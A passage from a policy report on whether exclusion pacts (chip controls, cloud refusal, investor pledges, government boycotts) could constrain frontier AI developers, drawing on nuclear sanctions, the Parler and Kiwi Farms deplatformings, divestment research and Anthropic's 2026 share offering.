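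Any country without a bomb could be claimed as a hidden success. Miller's theory is more useful than such a claim because it predicts which countries should refrain from seeking a bomb, and when. It also predicts that sanctions can stop an existing programme if the government didn't expect them or underestimated them. South Korea and Taiwan fit this prediction, since American pressure led both to give up programmes they had begun before Congress passed the new laws.

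The NPT took effect in 1970 and the suppliers first met in 1975, close enough in time to the American sanctions that their effects are hard to separate. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty already existed. In the statistical analysis, both ratifying the treaty and depending on the United States reduced the chance that a country would pursue weapons. Miller also doubts that supply controls explain why no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late 1970s while others have. The Soviet Union and the main European suppliers also took part in those controls, so they should have affected both groups.

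American troops complicate the measure of dependence because Washington can threaten to withdraw them, but they also protect the host country, which then has less need for a bomb. That protection can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea started its programme while American troops were there. Julia Macdonald, who took part in the roundtable with Coe, notes that Miller had few internal records from the governments that faced sanctions and often inferred from their actions whether they believed the threat. But a government might give up its programme for domestic reasons, or continue because it thought it could hide the work.

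Jayita Sarkar, a historian, argues that the United States enforced its policy too selectively for the policy to deserve so much credit. Washington tolerated Pakistan's programme and let fuel shipments to India continue after Congress tightened the law in 1978. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but says that American policy still changed markedly. European allies had exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, and Miller knows of no clear case since then of a European state sponsoring such a sale.

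Deterrence also requires governments to trust that restraint will be rewarded, as Miller argues in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Center for a New American Security, 2019). Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran although Iran was keeping to its nuclear agreement. India, by contrast, kept its weapons and gained access to nuclear trade. A government that compares these cases could reasonably conclude that it would be better off resisting pressure than complying.

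### What carries over to AI

The nuclear comparison works best for chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens advanced AI chips to enriched uranium, because both are hard to make and governments can potentially track them. Chips may be even easier to control, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones, while each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the export controls on chips that began in October 2022 as the start of a de facto non-proliferation regime.

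AI is also dual-use. A model that helps design drugs may help someone design a pathogen, as *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes, so members of a pact can't simply ban the dangerous product and sell the harmless one. Prestige probably matters in both fields. American officials expected France to cooperate partly because more nuclear powers would erode its status. A government that sees advanced AI as a mark of national standing may be reluctant to depend on foreigners for it.

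The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that AI models are software. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough without material such as enriched uranium, which can't be copied. Once a trained model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, become public, anyone can easily copy the model. A pact that withholds chips can make it harder to train a new model, but it can't recall one that has already spread. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, reports that researchers therefore consider it more feasible to control physical inputs such as chips than to monitor what AI systems can do.

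Governments ran the main nuclear weapons programmes and could license exports of the technology, whereas private companies lead AI development and compete for customers. The nuclear suppliers took 18 years after India's first test to agree on full-scope safeguards, while AI developers release more capable models every few months. A pact negotiated at the suppliers' pace would regulate technology many generations out of date.

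If Miller's finding applies to AI, a threat of exclusion should work best on companies or states that have not yet started developing frontier AI and that depend on the pact's members for chips, money or customers. Today's frontier developers have already started, so in that respect they are more like the 22 nuclear programmes that were already under way, of which sanctions stopped three.

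## Internet companies that cut off Parler and Kiwi Farms

Internet companies can cut off a target far faster than the nuclear suppliers did, often within days, because they can usually drop a customer under their own terms of service. In January 2021 the main app stores removed the social network Parler, and then its web host dropped it. In late 2022 about ten companies withdrew services from Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment.

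Neither case involved a formal pact. Apple (2021) told two members of the US Congress that it had not coordinated with Google or Amazon over Parler, and Cloudflare, the best-known company to drop Kiwi Farms, said it had decided alone. But their refusals affected the targets much as a pact would have, and they show how quickly a target can find new suppliers.

### The layers a website depends on

A *host* stores a website and sends its pages to visitors. A *protection service* filters out denial-of-service attacks, which are floods of junk traffic meant to knock a site offline. Other companies register the site's address, called its domain name, and network carriers move the data. App stores control how most people install phone apps.

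| Layer | Who refused | What the target did |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Amazon (Parler) | Moved to a small host, SkySilk |
| Protection against attack | Cloudflare, DDoS-Guard, DiamWall (Kiwi Farms) | Built its own filter |
| Domain names | DreamHost, the provider of its ".top" address (Kiwi Farms) | Used other addresses |
| Network carriers | Zayo, Lumen, Arelion, GTT, Voxility (Kiwi Farms) | Sent traffic through other carriers |
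| App stores | Apple, Google (Parler) | Changed its moderation to satisfy Apple |

Refusals matter more in layers with few suppliers. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023), the most detailed study of the Kiwi Farms case, reports that there are a great many hosts but only about 15 Tier-1 networks, the largest carriers. Only two authorities issued security certificates for sites on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides a site's location. One of them, Harica in Greece, announced in May 2023 that it would revoke Kiwi Farms' certificates. It postponed the decision a day later because someone pointed out how few alternatives the forum had.

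### Kiwi Farms finds new suppliers

Companies had refused to deal with Kiwi Farms long before 2022. Mastercard, Visa and PayPal cut it off in 2016, and hundreds of companies that rent out virtual servers banned it between 2014 and 2019. DreamHost stopped registering its domain in 2021 but gave it 14 days to find a replacement. Vu and colleagues found that none of this reduced activity on the forum.

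On 5 August 2022, a Kiwi Farms member falsely told police in London, Ontario, that Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian transgender activist, had committed murder and was planning more. Such hoaxes are meant to send armed police to the victim's home. Forum members then tracked and threatened Sorrenti and her family. On 22 August, she started a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare, the forum's protection service, drop it.

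Cloudflare at first defended its policy of protecting sites regardless of their content, though it had dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017 and the extremist message board 8chan in 2019. According to Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong*, Cloudflare called both decisions "dangerous" because they would increase the pressure on infrastructure companies to shut down other sites. The company also argued that withdrawing protection leaves a site open to illegal attacks.

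Cloudflare reversed its position on 3 September 2022 and blocked Kiwi Farms. *Blocking Kiwifarms* (Cloudflare, 2022) explains that threats on the forum had escalated over 48 hours into an "immediate threat to human life", and that the police were moving too slowly. The company denied acting directly because of the campaign. It also warned that the forum would probably find other suppliers, as the Daily Stormer and 8chan had done.

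Kiwi Farms moved to DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, which dropped it on 5 September. DiamWall then protected it until 15 September. The forum was completely offline from 19 to 26 September and again for a week in October, after Zayo blocked it. It returned on 30 October through other carriers. By then its operator had built a filter against attacks, and the forum later ran on a hosting company he had founded. The forum hardened by becoming more self-reliant, which left fewer outside companies that could refuse to serve it.

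### What the forum lost, and why the pressure faded

Cloudflare's refusal to serve Kiwi Farms reduced posting by only about 20%. It also publicised the forum, with Google searches for it rising sevenfold and visits briefly rising by about half. Activity stopped only when all of the forum's web addresses failed. Many users then moved to its Telegram channels, but they returned once the site was back. Activity on the forum's main rival, Lolcow Farm, did not change significantly.

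By the end of 2022, daily activity on Kiwi Farms had fallen by about half, as measured by posts, threads, active users and traffic. Vu and colleagues also report that 87% of casual users left, compared with about half of the core users, who had written 80% of the posts. But together these groups include everyone who had posted since 2013, many of whom must have left before 2022, so the drop in daily activity is better evidence of the disruption's effect.

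The disruption also attracted about 1,500 newcomers. For two weeks, their posts scored 2 to 2.5 times higher than before on automated measures of toxicity and of attacks on people's identity, well above existing members' posts. Their scores then fell to the same level as everyone else's. Vu and colleagues had no data on offline harassment, so they could not tell whether the forum's victims were any safer.

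The campaign lost momentum as soon as it seemed to have won. Its supporters posted almost 900 tweets on 25 August, but fewer than 100 per day once Cloudflare and DDoS-Guard had acted, and almost none two weeks later. Sorrenti declared the forum dead and said she was moving on. The forum's return did not revive the campaign for long. The forum's operator had much more reason to persist than the campaigners did, and he had the technical skill to rebuild. He had also publicly condemned crimes committed through the forum, which made it harder for the police to arrest him.

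Public anger had been a large part of *F*, the penalty for supplying the target, and it disappeared when the campaigners lost interest. No organisation existed to monitor the forum's new suppliers or press them to drop it. Vu and colleagues add that activity at some point regained its earlier level, despite further interruptions in 2023. The forum then operated mainly on the dark web from May to July of that year.

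### Parler comes back with new rules

Parler had about 2.3 million daily users in January 2021, many of them on the American right. After supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January, Apple found posts on Parler that called for violence against specific people. On 8 January, Apple gave Parler 24 hours to remove such posts and explain how it would improve its moderation. Parler's answer did not satisfy Apple, which removed the app from its store, as did Google. Amazon stopped hosting the site on 11 January, saying Parler had ignored repeated warnings about violent content, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Parler back online after getting boot from Amazon over riot* (2021).

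People who already had the app could have kept using it without the app stores, but not without a host. Many large hosts turned Parler away, yet one willing host was enough to bring back a network with millions of users. Firstpost (2021) reports that Parler returned on 15 February with the help of SkySilk, a small provider near Los Angeles, and a Russian company that supplied other services.

Parler also made a concession by returning with new guidelines and a promise to remove incitement, as WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* describes. In April, after more negotiation over moderation, Apple agreed to readmit the app. Apple had set a condition that Parler could meet and stay in business. Cloudflare offered Kiwi Farms no such terms, and it is hard to imagine any that would have satisfied the campaigners and left the forum recognisable.

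The new rules seem to have had some effect. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that existing users' posts became less toxic. These users also shared fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience articles, but linked to more sites of questionable reliability.

In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues examined where users went during the shutdown. Their data came from people who had agreed to let a company track their internet use. They compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other lightly moderated networks, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram. Any change that affected both groups, such as excitement about the riot, should cancel out.

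The shutdown reduced the chance that a Parler user would visit Parler on a given day by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 points on phones. But it raised the chance that they would visit one of the other networks by 10.9 points on computers and 15.9 points on phones. The change across all these networks together was small and not statistically significant. The companies suppressed Parler for a few weeks but didn't contain the activity they objected to. An AI developer's customers might likewise move to a rival that is no more careful.

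### When a banned community shrinks and hardens

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues studied two communities that left the discussion site Reddit for websites of their own in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020). Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women or society for their lack of a partner, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, from posting. By then, the forum's moderators had used the warning from an earlier sanction to build a backup site.

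The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it. Daily posts fell by 55% in the Trump community and by 73% in the incel community, and both attracted fewer newcomers. Average posts per member rose, mainly because the most active users were the ones who moved. Among members whose usernames the researchers matched across both sites, activity typically fell.

The Trump community also grew more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its usual opponents, such as Democrats or leftists, the share rated toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42%. The incel community showed no significant change in toxicity. Even in the Trump community, the number of toxic posts probably fell. If posts about those opponents declined by 55%, as posts overall did, the 42% higher rate of toxicity would still leave only 64% as many toxic posts as before. Whether that is an improvement depends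 on whether the danger comes from the amount of hostile talk or from a small group of committed people.

Other studies report mixed results. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* found that members of two banned Reddit communities generally posted less on Voat, a less moderated alternative. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites an analysis in which people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic on Gab. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) concludes that bans reduced the attention individual influencers received across the internet.

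The studies disagree partly because they track different activity. A study that follows a community to one new site misses members who went elsewhere or read without posting. The Parler study, which tracked visits to many sites, found no overall decline. The falls of 55% and 73% may overstate how much the bans reduced people's involvement.

### Cloud providers as gatekeepers for AI

A forum can survive with one willing host, but a frontier developer needs far more computing power than a small host can supply. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's data centres have as much computing power as 1.7 million Nvidia H100 AI chips. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million at the end of 2025.

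A few companies control most of the supply of computing power. Amazon had 26% of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). These figures cover all cloud infrastructure, not just AI. Ownership of AI chips is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

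Anthropic would find it hard to replace the three largest cloud providers if they refused to serve it. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. All the other cloud companies together sold about $66 billion of services that quarter, so they would have to devote about 15% of their sales to Anthropic. The real share would be higher, because much of what they sell is unsuitable for AI. They could still make room by moving other customers to the three largest providers, but this would take time.

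The same numbers show why a cloud provider would be reluctant to refuse a frontier developer. Refusing could lose it billions of dollars a year, and its competitors would be eager to take over the contract. Cloudflare, by comparison, lost very little by dropping Kiwi Farms, since most of the sites it protects don't pay.

A provider also has to know who its customers are and what they are doing. Egan and Heim, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), propose that the US government make providers check their customers' identities, as banks do. The checks would apply above a threshold of computing power, which the government would set high enough to spare ordinary customers and adjust as the technology changes. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would also need staff who could enforce the rules,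 and agreements with other countries so that customers couldn't avoid the rules by going abroad.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examines technical questions, including how providers could classify a customer's workload and add up the computing power it uses. Suppose the threshold is 100 units and a developer rents 40 from each of three providers through different subsidiaries. The developer uses 120 units, but no provider sees a customer above the threshold. To detect this, someone has to combine the providers' records and work out who owns the subsidiaries.

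Such a scheme would raise *p*, the chance of catching a member that supplies the target, but someone would still have to decide whom to refuse. Cloudflare wanted legal authorities to decide and complained that no procedure existed for emergencies. Vu and colleagues doubt that courts could keep up with a target that moves from one supplier to another, since each new order might take months. Courts would have less trouble keeping up with a frontier developer, which can't move work running on a million chips to another supplier in a weekend.

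### Providers that own part of the developer

The largest providers also have stakes in the developers they might have to refuse. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by November 2024, and Google is also an investor in Anthropic.

A provider's stake in a developer can matter more than their rental contract. Suppose a provider earns $2 billion a year in profit from its contract with a developer worth $400 billion, and owns 15% of the developer. If cutting the developer off reduced its value by a tenth, the provider's stake would lose $6 billion, three times the annual profit from the contract. The stake would also give the provider a reason to accept weak evidence that the developer was being careful.

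Owning a stake in a developer could also make a provider more cautious, because an accident would reduce the stake's value. A large shareholder could press for changes privately without cutting the developer off. The provider's interests are harder to predict if it also builds its own models. Google competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could gain by calling a rival reckless. Any agreement among providers to refuse service to a rival would also raise questions of competition law.

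### Developers that own their data centres

Cloud providers have little leverage over developers that don't need to rent computing power. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories can use their parent companies' huge stocks of chips, although Epoch AI notes that Meta also rents some capacity. Before SpaceX acquired it in 2026, xAI already owned most of the computing power it used. Anyone who wanted to cut these companies off would have to act further up the supply chain, for example through chip makers.

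OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed. Epoch AI found that they owned very little of the hardware they used. OpenAI rented from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented from companies such as Amazon and Google. But both have shown interest in owning more, and *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein 2026) describes the AI labs as turning into large data-centre companies. A threat to withdraw cloud services would give them another reason to own their hardware.

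A developer with its own data centres can also replace the computing power that cloud providers withdraw from a developer with none. SpaceX, including xAI, had 3% of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, more than CoreWeave, so a pact of cloud providers without SpaceX would leave the target with a substantial supplier.

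## Investors and banks that pledge to withhold money

A developer that builds its own data centres depends less on cloud providers but needs far more money up front, which investors and banks could refuse to supply. Investors have tried this against apartheid South Africa, fossil fuel companies and makers of cluster munitions. In autumn 2026, critics of Anthropic tried to slow its initial public offering.

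Campaigners expect refusing to lend or invest to work in two ways. It should raise the target's *cost of capital*, the return it must offer to persuade people to lend to it or buy its shares. A data centre expected to return 9% a year is worth building if capital costs 8%, but not if it costs 10%. Refusal may also stigmatise the target, so that staff, customers and politicians avoid it even if it can still raise money.

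An investor who refuses to buy a company's new shares withholds money from the company. In *divestment*, an investor usually sells existing shares to another investor, so the company neither gains nor loses money directly.

### South Africa

About 150 educational institutions had divested over apartheid by the end of the 1980s. Economists Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan later found no discernible effect of the boycott on South Africa's financial markets or on the share prices of American companies that operated there. They suggested that it had mostly moved shares to "more indifferent investors and countries" (quoted in NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*).

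Share prices are an insensitive test, because most of these American companies did little business in South Africa. If a company's South African branch made up 1% of its value and the boycott destroyed a tenth of that branch's value, the share price would fall by 0.1%, too little to notice. But Welch also found no significant change on the Johannesburg stock exchange after a 1986 American law restricted trade with South Africa and bank loans to it, according to the Daily Bruin (2014). A student campaigner who heard Welch speak replied that divestment is a political tool, not an economic one, and share prices can't show whether it worked politically.

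Banks had a more visible effect. In the summer of 1985, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other foreign banks followed. The rand collapsed and the government suspended repayments on much of its foreign debt. The banks probably acted more from fear of losses than from opposition to apartheid. Still, borrowers needed the money within months, and few other lenders wanted to replace the banks.

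### Why the shares find new owners

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital. They argue that new owners won't run the company better, since the people who sell for moral reasons probably care more than the people who buy. Divestment therefore has to work through the share price. Other investors will buy the shares only at a discount, and the lower price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money.

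Suppose all shares are worth $100, of which $25 are in companies that some investors want to avoid. Those investors own 2% of everything, so they have 50 cents' worth to sell. The other investors already hold $24.50 of these shares and need to increase that by only 2%. They can pay for the increase by selling 50 cents' worth of other shares to the divesting investors. If the two kinds of shares tend to rise and fall together, the swap barely changes anyone's risk, so a tiny discount is enough to persuade the other investors to buy.

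A textbook model, in which investors trade risk against return and the shunned shares are about as volatile as the market, gives the rise in the cost of capital as roughly

*M* × *d* × *s*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *r*²)

Here *M* is the extra return that shares pay over safe bonds, *d* is the targeted companies' fraction of the market, *s* is the fraction of all capital held by investors who shun them, and *r* is the correlation between the shunned shares and the rest. Berk and van Binsbergen put *s* below 2% and *d* at about a quarter. With illustrative values of 6% for *M* and 0.925 for *r*, the formula gives 0.44 basis points, which matches their estimate. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a company that raises $100 million would have to earn an extra $4,400 a year.

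| Capital held by investors who shun the target | Rise in its cost of capital |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.9 |

The effect of divestment rises steeply only when few investors remain to buy the shares. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that socially conscious investors would need to make up more than 80% of the market to make a significant difference. They also found that entering or leaving the index tracked by the largest social index fund had little effect on companies' share prices.

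Other researchers find larger effects. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk reported in 2009 that shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies had earned unusually high returns, as would be expected if many investors avoid the shares and so keep their price low. Luo and Balvers, in *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, attribute these returns to a premium for the risk of an investor boycott. Critics of Hong and Kacperczyk's result argue that such companies are just more profitable than average. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Climate Capitalists* describes a study that uses managers' statements on conference calls to measure what companies believe their cost of capital to be. This perceived cost has fallen for greener firms since sustainable investing began to grow rapidly around 2016. Managers may therefore respond to a difference that is barely visible in share prices.

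Coal companies have more trouble replacing bank loans than replacing shareholders. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that coal companies whose banks had adopted strict policies against coal borrowed less and were more likely to close power plants. A coal company has a few banks that know its business, while its shares have millions of potential buyers. Pledges can therefore cover a large share of a company's potential lenders even when they cover a negligible share of its potential shareholders.

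### Can dearer capital make a company worse?

Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that even successful divestment can backfire. They ranked companies by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue and found that the dirtiest fifth emitted about 260 times as much per dollar as the cleanest fifth. A 1% improvement by a dirty company therefore prevents more emissions than eliminating those of two clean companies with the same revenue. Dirty companies' emissions per dollar rose when capital became more expensive for them and fell when it became cheaper. Clean companies hardly changed either way, since they had so little to cut.

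The likely reason is that a company short of cash keeps running the equipment it has and postpones cleaner investments that take years to pay off, which entrenches the behavior investors wanted to change.

A company's total emissions can fall even if its emissions per dollar rise. If more expensive capital shrinks its revenue by 10% and raises its emissions per dollar by 5%, its total emissions fall by 5.5%. That helps the climate only if competitors don't take over the lost sales. Investors can also give a company a reason to clean up by promising to return once it improves. Hartzmark and Shue think this incentive is weak in practice, because sustainable investors reward percentage cuts by companies that were already clean. But if divestment adds less than a basis point to the cost of capital, as Berk and van Binsbergen estimate, it is too weak to do much good or much harm.

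The same worry applies to AI. Safety research costs money now and may not earn anything for years, so a developer short of funds could cut that research before cutting the training of its next model. But training frontier models is so expensive that a large rise in the cost of capital would also slow the developer down.

### The net-zero alliances come apart

Asset managers formed a climate alliance in December 2020, and banks and insurers formed their own in 2021. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set interim targets. No rule required them to drop a particular customer, so the alliances were looser than an exclusion pact. Opponents still treated them as a boycott of fossil fuels.

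The insurers left first, starting with the German reinsurer Munich Re, which quit the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance at the end of March 2023. Zurich followed within days. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to members asking about possible antitrust violations, and Swiss Re, AXA and Allianz left by the end of the month. The alliance closed in April 2024.

The banks stayed in their alliance until a month after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December, and the other five of the six largest American banks had left by 7 January 2025. Large Canadian and Japanese banks followed. In April the remaining members loosened the alliance's temperature goal, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. The alliance suspended its work in August and closed in October 2025.

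Departing members gave different reasons. Munich Re said that insurers could do little together without material antitrust risk and that it would pursue its climate goals alone. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left the asset managers' alliance in January 2025, saying that membership had caused confusion and brought legal inquiries from public officials. Goldman Sachs cited its own progress and regulators' growing reporting requirements. None of the big American banks publicly blamed Trump's victory, although the timing suggests that they expected a hostile government. House Republicans had already subpoenaed financial companies and accused them of belonging to a "climate cartel".

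Lost business was a more concrete threat. A 2021 Texas law restricts state investment in financial companies that "boycott" energy companies, and the state put BlackRock on its list in 2022. In March 2024 a Texas schools fund withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock, less than 0.1% of what the company managed. Texas took BlackRock off the list in June 2025, after the company had left the alliance. Texas thus won a concession by excluding a company it had accused of boycotting the energy industry.

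Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov estimated that Texas towns and other public borrowers paid an extra $303 million to $532 million in interest on $32 billion of bonds in the first eight months after Texas laws drove several large banks out of the market. Leaving a pledge could also cost an asset manager money. In 2025 the Dutch pension fund PFZW withdrew about €14 billion from BlackRock, partly over its record on sustainability.

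The condition for staying in a pact, *g* < *pF* + *qV*, needs another term to cover such cases. If outsiders punish a member simply for belonging, at a cost *R*, it stays only if

*g* + *R* < *pF* + *qV*

Texas and the attorneys general raised *R*. The alliances could do almost nothing to offset this, because a bank could leave by announcing its exit. The last term then shrank as members left. Barclays, for example, said it left because most global banks had already gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to be useful.

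The departures may not have hurt the climate much. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found that banks in the alliance had not cut lending to high-emission sectors more than other banks had, or charged those borrowers more. Many of the banks that left also kept their own targets.

### Texas against BlackRock

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which held large stakes in competing coal companies. The states accuse the asset managers of using those stakes, and their membership of climate alliances, to make the companies produce less coal, and say this raised electricity prices. The asset managers deny the accusations. In May 2025 the federal antitrust authorities filed a statement supporting the states' legal arguments. On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle dismissed three of the state-law claims but let most of the case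 proceed. He considered only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, and did not decide whether it happened.

The case complicates Berk and van Binsbergen's advice to buy shares and vote them instead of selling. The states object to what the asset managers allegedly did as owners, so voting together can carry as much legal risk as withholding money together. Companies that agree to refuse business face further problems under the law on group boycotts, which a later section covers.

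### Why cluster munitions were easier

Investors have excluded cluster-munition makers for almost two decades. The 2008 treaty defined the weapon, so investors did not have to agree on a definition of their own. Belgium had banned investment in the producers a year earlier, and at least ten other countries later passed similar laws. Because such a law also binds local competitors, an investor loses no business to them by complying, and obeying a statute carries little antitrust risk.

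Cluster munitions also earned large arms companies little of their revenue, and several gave them up. Singapore's ST Engineering said in 2015 that it no longer made them. Textron, the last American producer, announced in 2016 that it would stop, but it blamed falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. The US government had just held up a transfer to Saudi Arabia. Investors may have made the decision easier, but customers seem to have mattered more. Hanwha, discussed in the KAIST case, sold its cluster munitions business to a company that kept making them.

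Even with a treaty in place, some investors did not withhold their money. The Dutch peace group PAX counted 88 financial institutions that together still had about $9 billion invested in seven producers in 2018. Most were from countries that had not joined the treaty.

### Who pays for frontier AI

A frontier developer needs new money much more than an established oil company does. In principle, this makes it more vulnerable to investors who refuse to buy new shares, since they withhold money from the company itself. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that such refusals matter when the project looks profitable, because other investors will provide the money.

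Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Anticipate Anthropic IPO* names Coatue and D1 Capital among Anthropic's backers. The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar have also invested, as have the cloud providers already discussed. Anthropic had been wary of money from Gulf governments, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a leaked memo that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that it would be hard to stay at the frontier without it. A pact of Western pension funds would not restrict that money. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from profits, so investors have even less influence over them.

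No investor coalition comparable to the climate alliances has adopted criteria for excluding frontier developers. The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, a group of institutional investors, presses technology companies to publish principles for the ethical use of AI. It relies on meetings and shareholder votes rather than refusing to invest.

### The campaign before Anthropic's share offering

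The most direct attempts to use investors' influence came before Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) of November 2026. The SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, first asked Anthropic to delay. It then asked Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, two of the banks arranging the sale, to postpone it, and on 10 November it wrote to prospective investors urging caution. The banks were a sensible target because few can handle an offering this large. But they also had a lot to lose, since a 1% fee on a $100 billion offering would earn them $1 billion.

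New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic in October to pause its IPO until it had resolved concerns about safety and governance, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine oversees pension funds with $330 billion. But the city had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic, according to 华尔街见闻's *纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, a Chinese report that cites CNBC. The funds could have refused to buy new shares, but even an order worth 1% of their assets would have been only 3.3% of a $100 billion offering.

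Anthropic agreed around that time to give METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the same level of access as an employee. This may not have been a concession to Levine, because 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官* (2026) dates the announcement to 15 October, a day before its report of the letter, and describes it as the first step in carrying out an earlier promise. 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) reports that in November officials from five Democratic-led states pressed the company to explain how its warnings of catastrophe fitted with its plan to list. They did not seek a boycott.

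The best-known protest came on 18 November, the day before trading began. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to court investors and of weakening its safety pledges. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of building AI faster. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers rarely agree about AI.

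The signers wrote that "we must reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, but they did not ask anyone to refuse its shares, promise to do so themselves or name a condition for dropping their objection. The statement was an attempt to stigmatise Anthropic, not an exclusion pact. The lack of specific demands may explain why people with such different views could sign it, since they would have struggled to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The statement was also unlikely to affect the sale much, because it came out on the day Anthropic was due to set its offer price, and banks normally collect most orders before then.

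Anthropic answered its critics in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company had tried to create a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

Anthropic's offering was the largest ever. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97, even though American share indexes fell to seven-month lows. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) puts the company's value after the first day at $1.75 trillion. These figures imply that Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which is what it had sought before a sell-off in technology shares led to reports in early November that it might have to accept less. Any effect the critics had on the price was too small to see.

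By 28 November Anthropic's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion, Nolan reports. Attributing the fall to the statement would require comparing Anthropic with other AI companies over the same days, and nervousness about the sector had begun before the critics published it. Anthropic keeps the money from the offering whatever happens to the share price. A lasting fall would hurt it mainly when it next sells shares or tries to recruit people whose pay depends on them.

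Oliver Hart's own research with Eleonora Broccardo and Luigi Zingales suggests that investors stay and vote instead of selling or boycotting. In their model, if most shareholders care even slightly about the harm a company does, voting leads to the best result for society, while selling generally does not. But this works only if shareholders' votes count. Levine warned on 2 November that Anthropic's offering would weaken shareholders' rights, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026).

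## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered US officials to stop using Anthropic's AI models because the company would not let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Almost nine months later, on the eve of Anthropic's share offering, critics called the company unsafe. People who propose shunning AI developers usually want to make them more careful, but the government shunned Anthropic for insisting on limits. Exclusion can therefore serve either side of the argument about AI safety.

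### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

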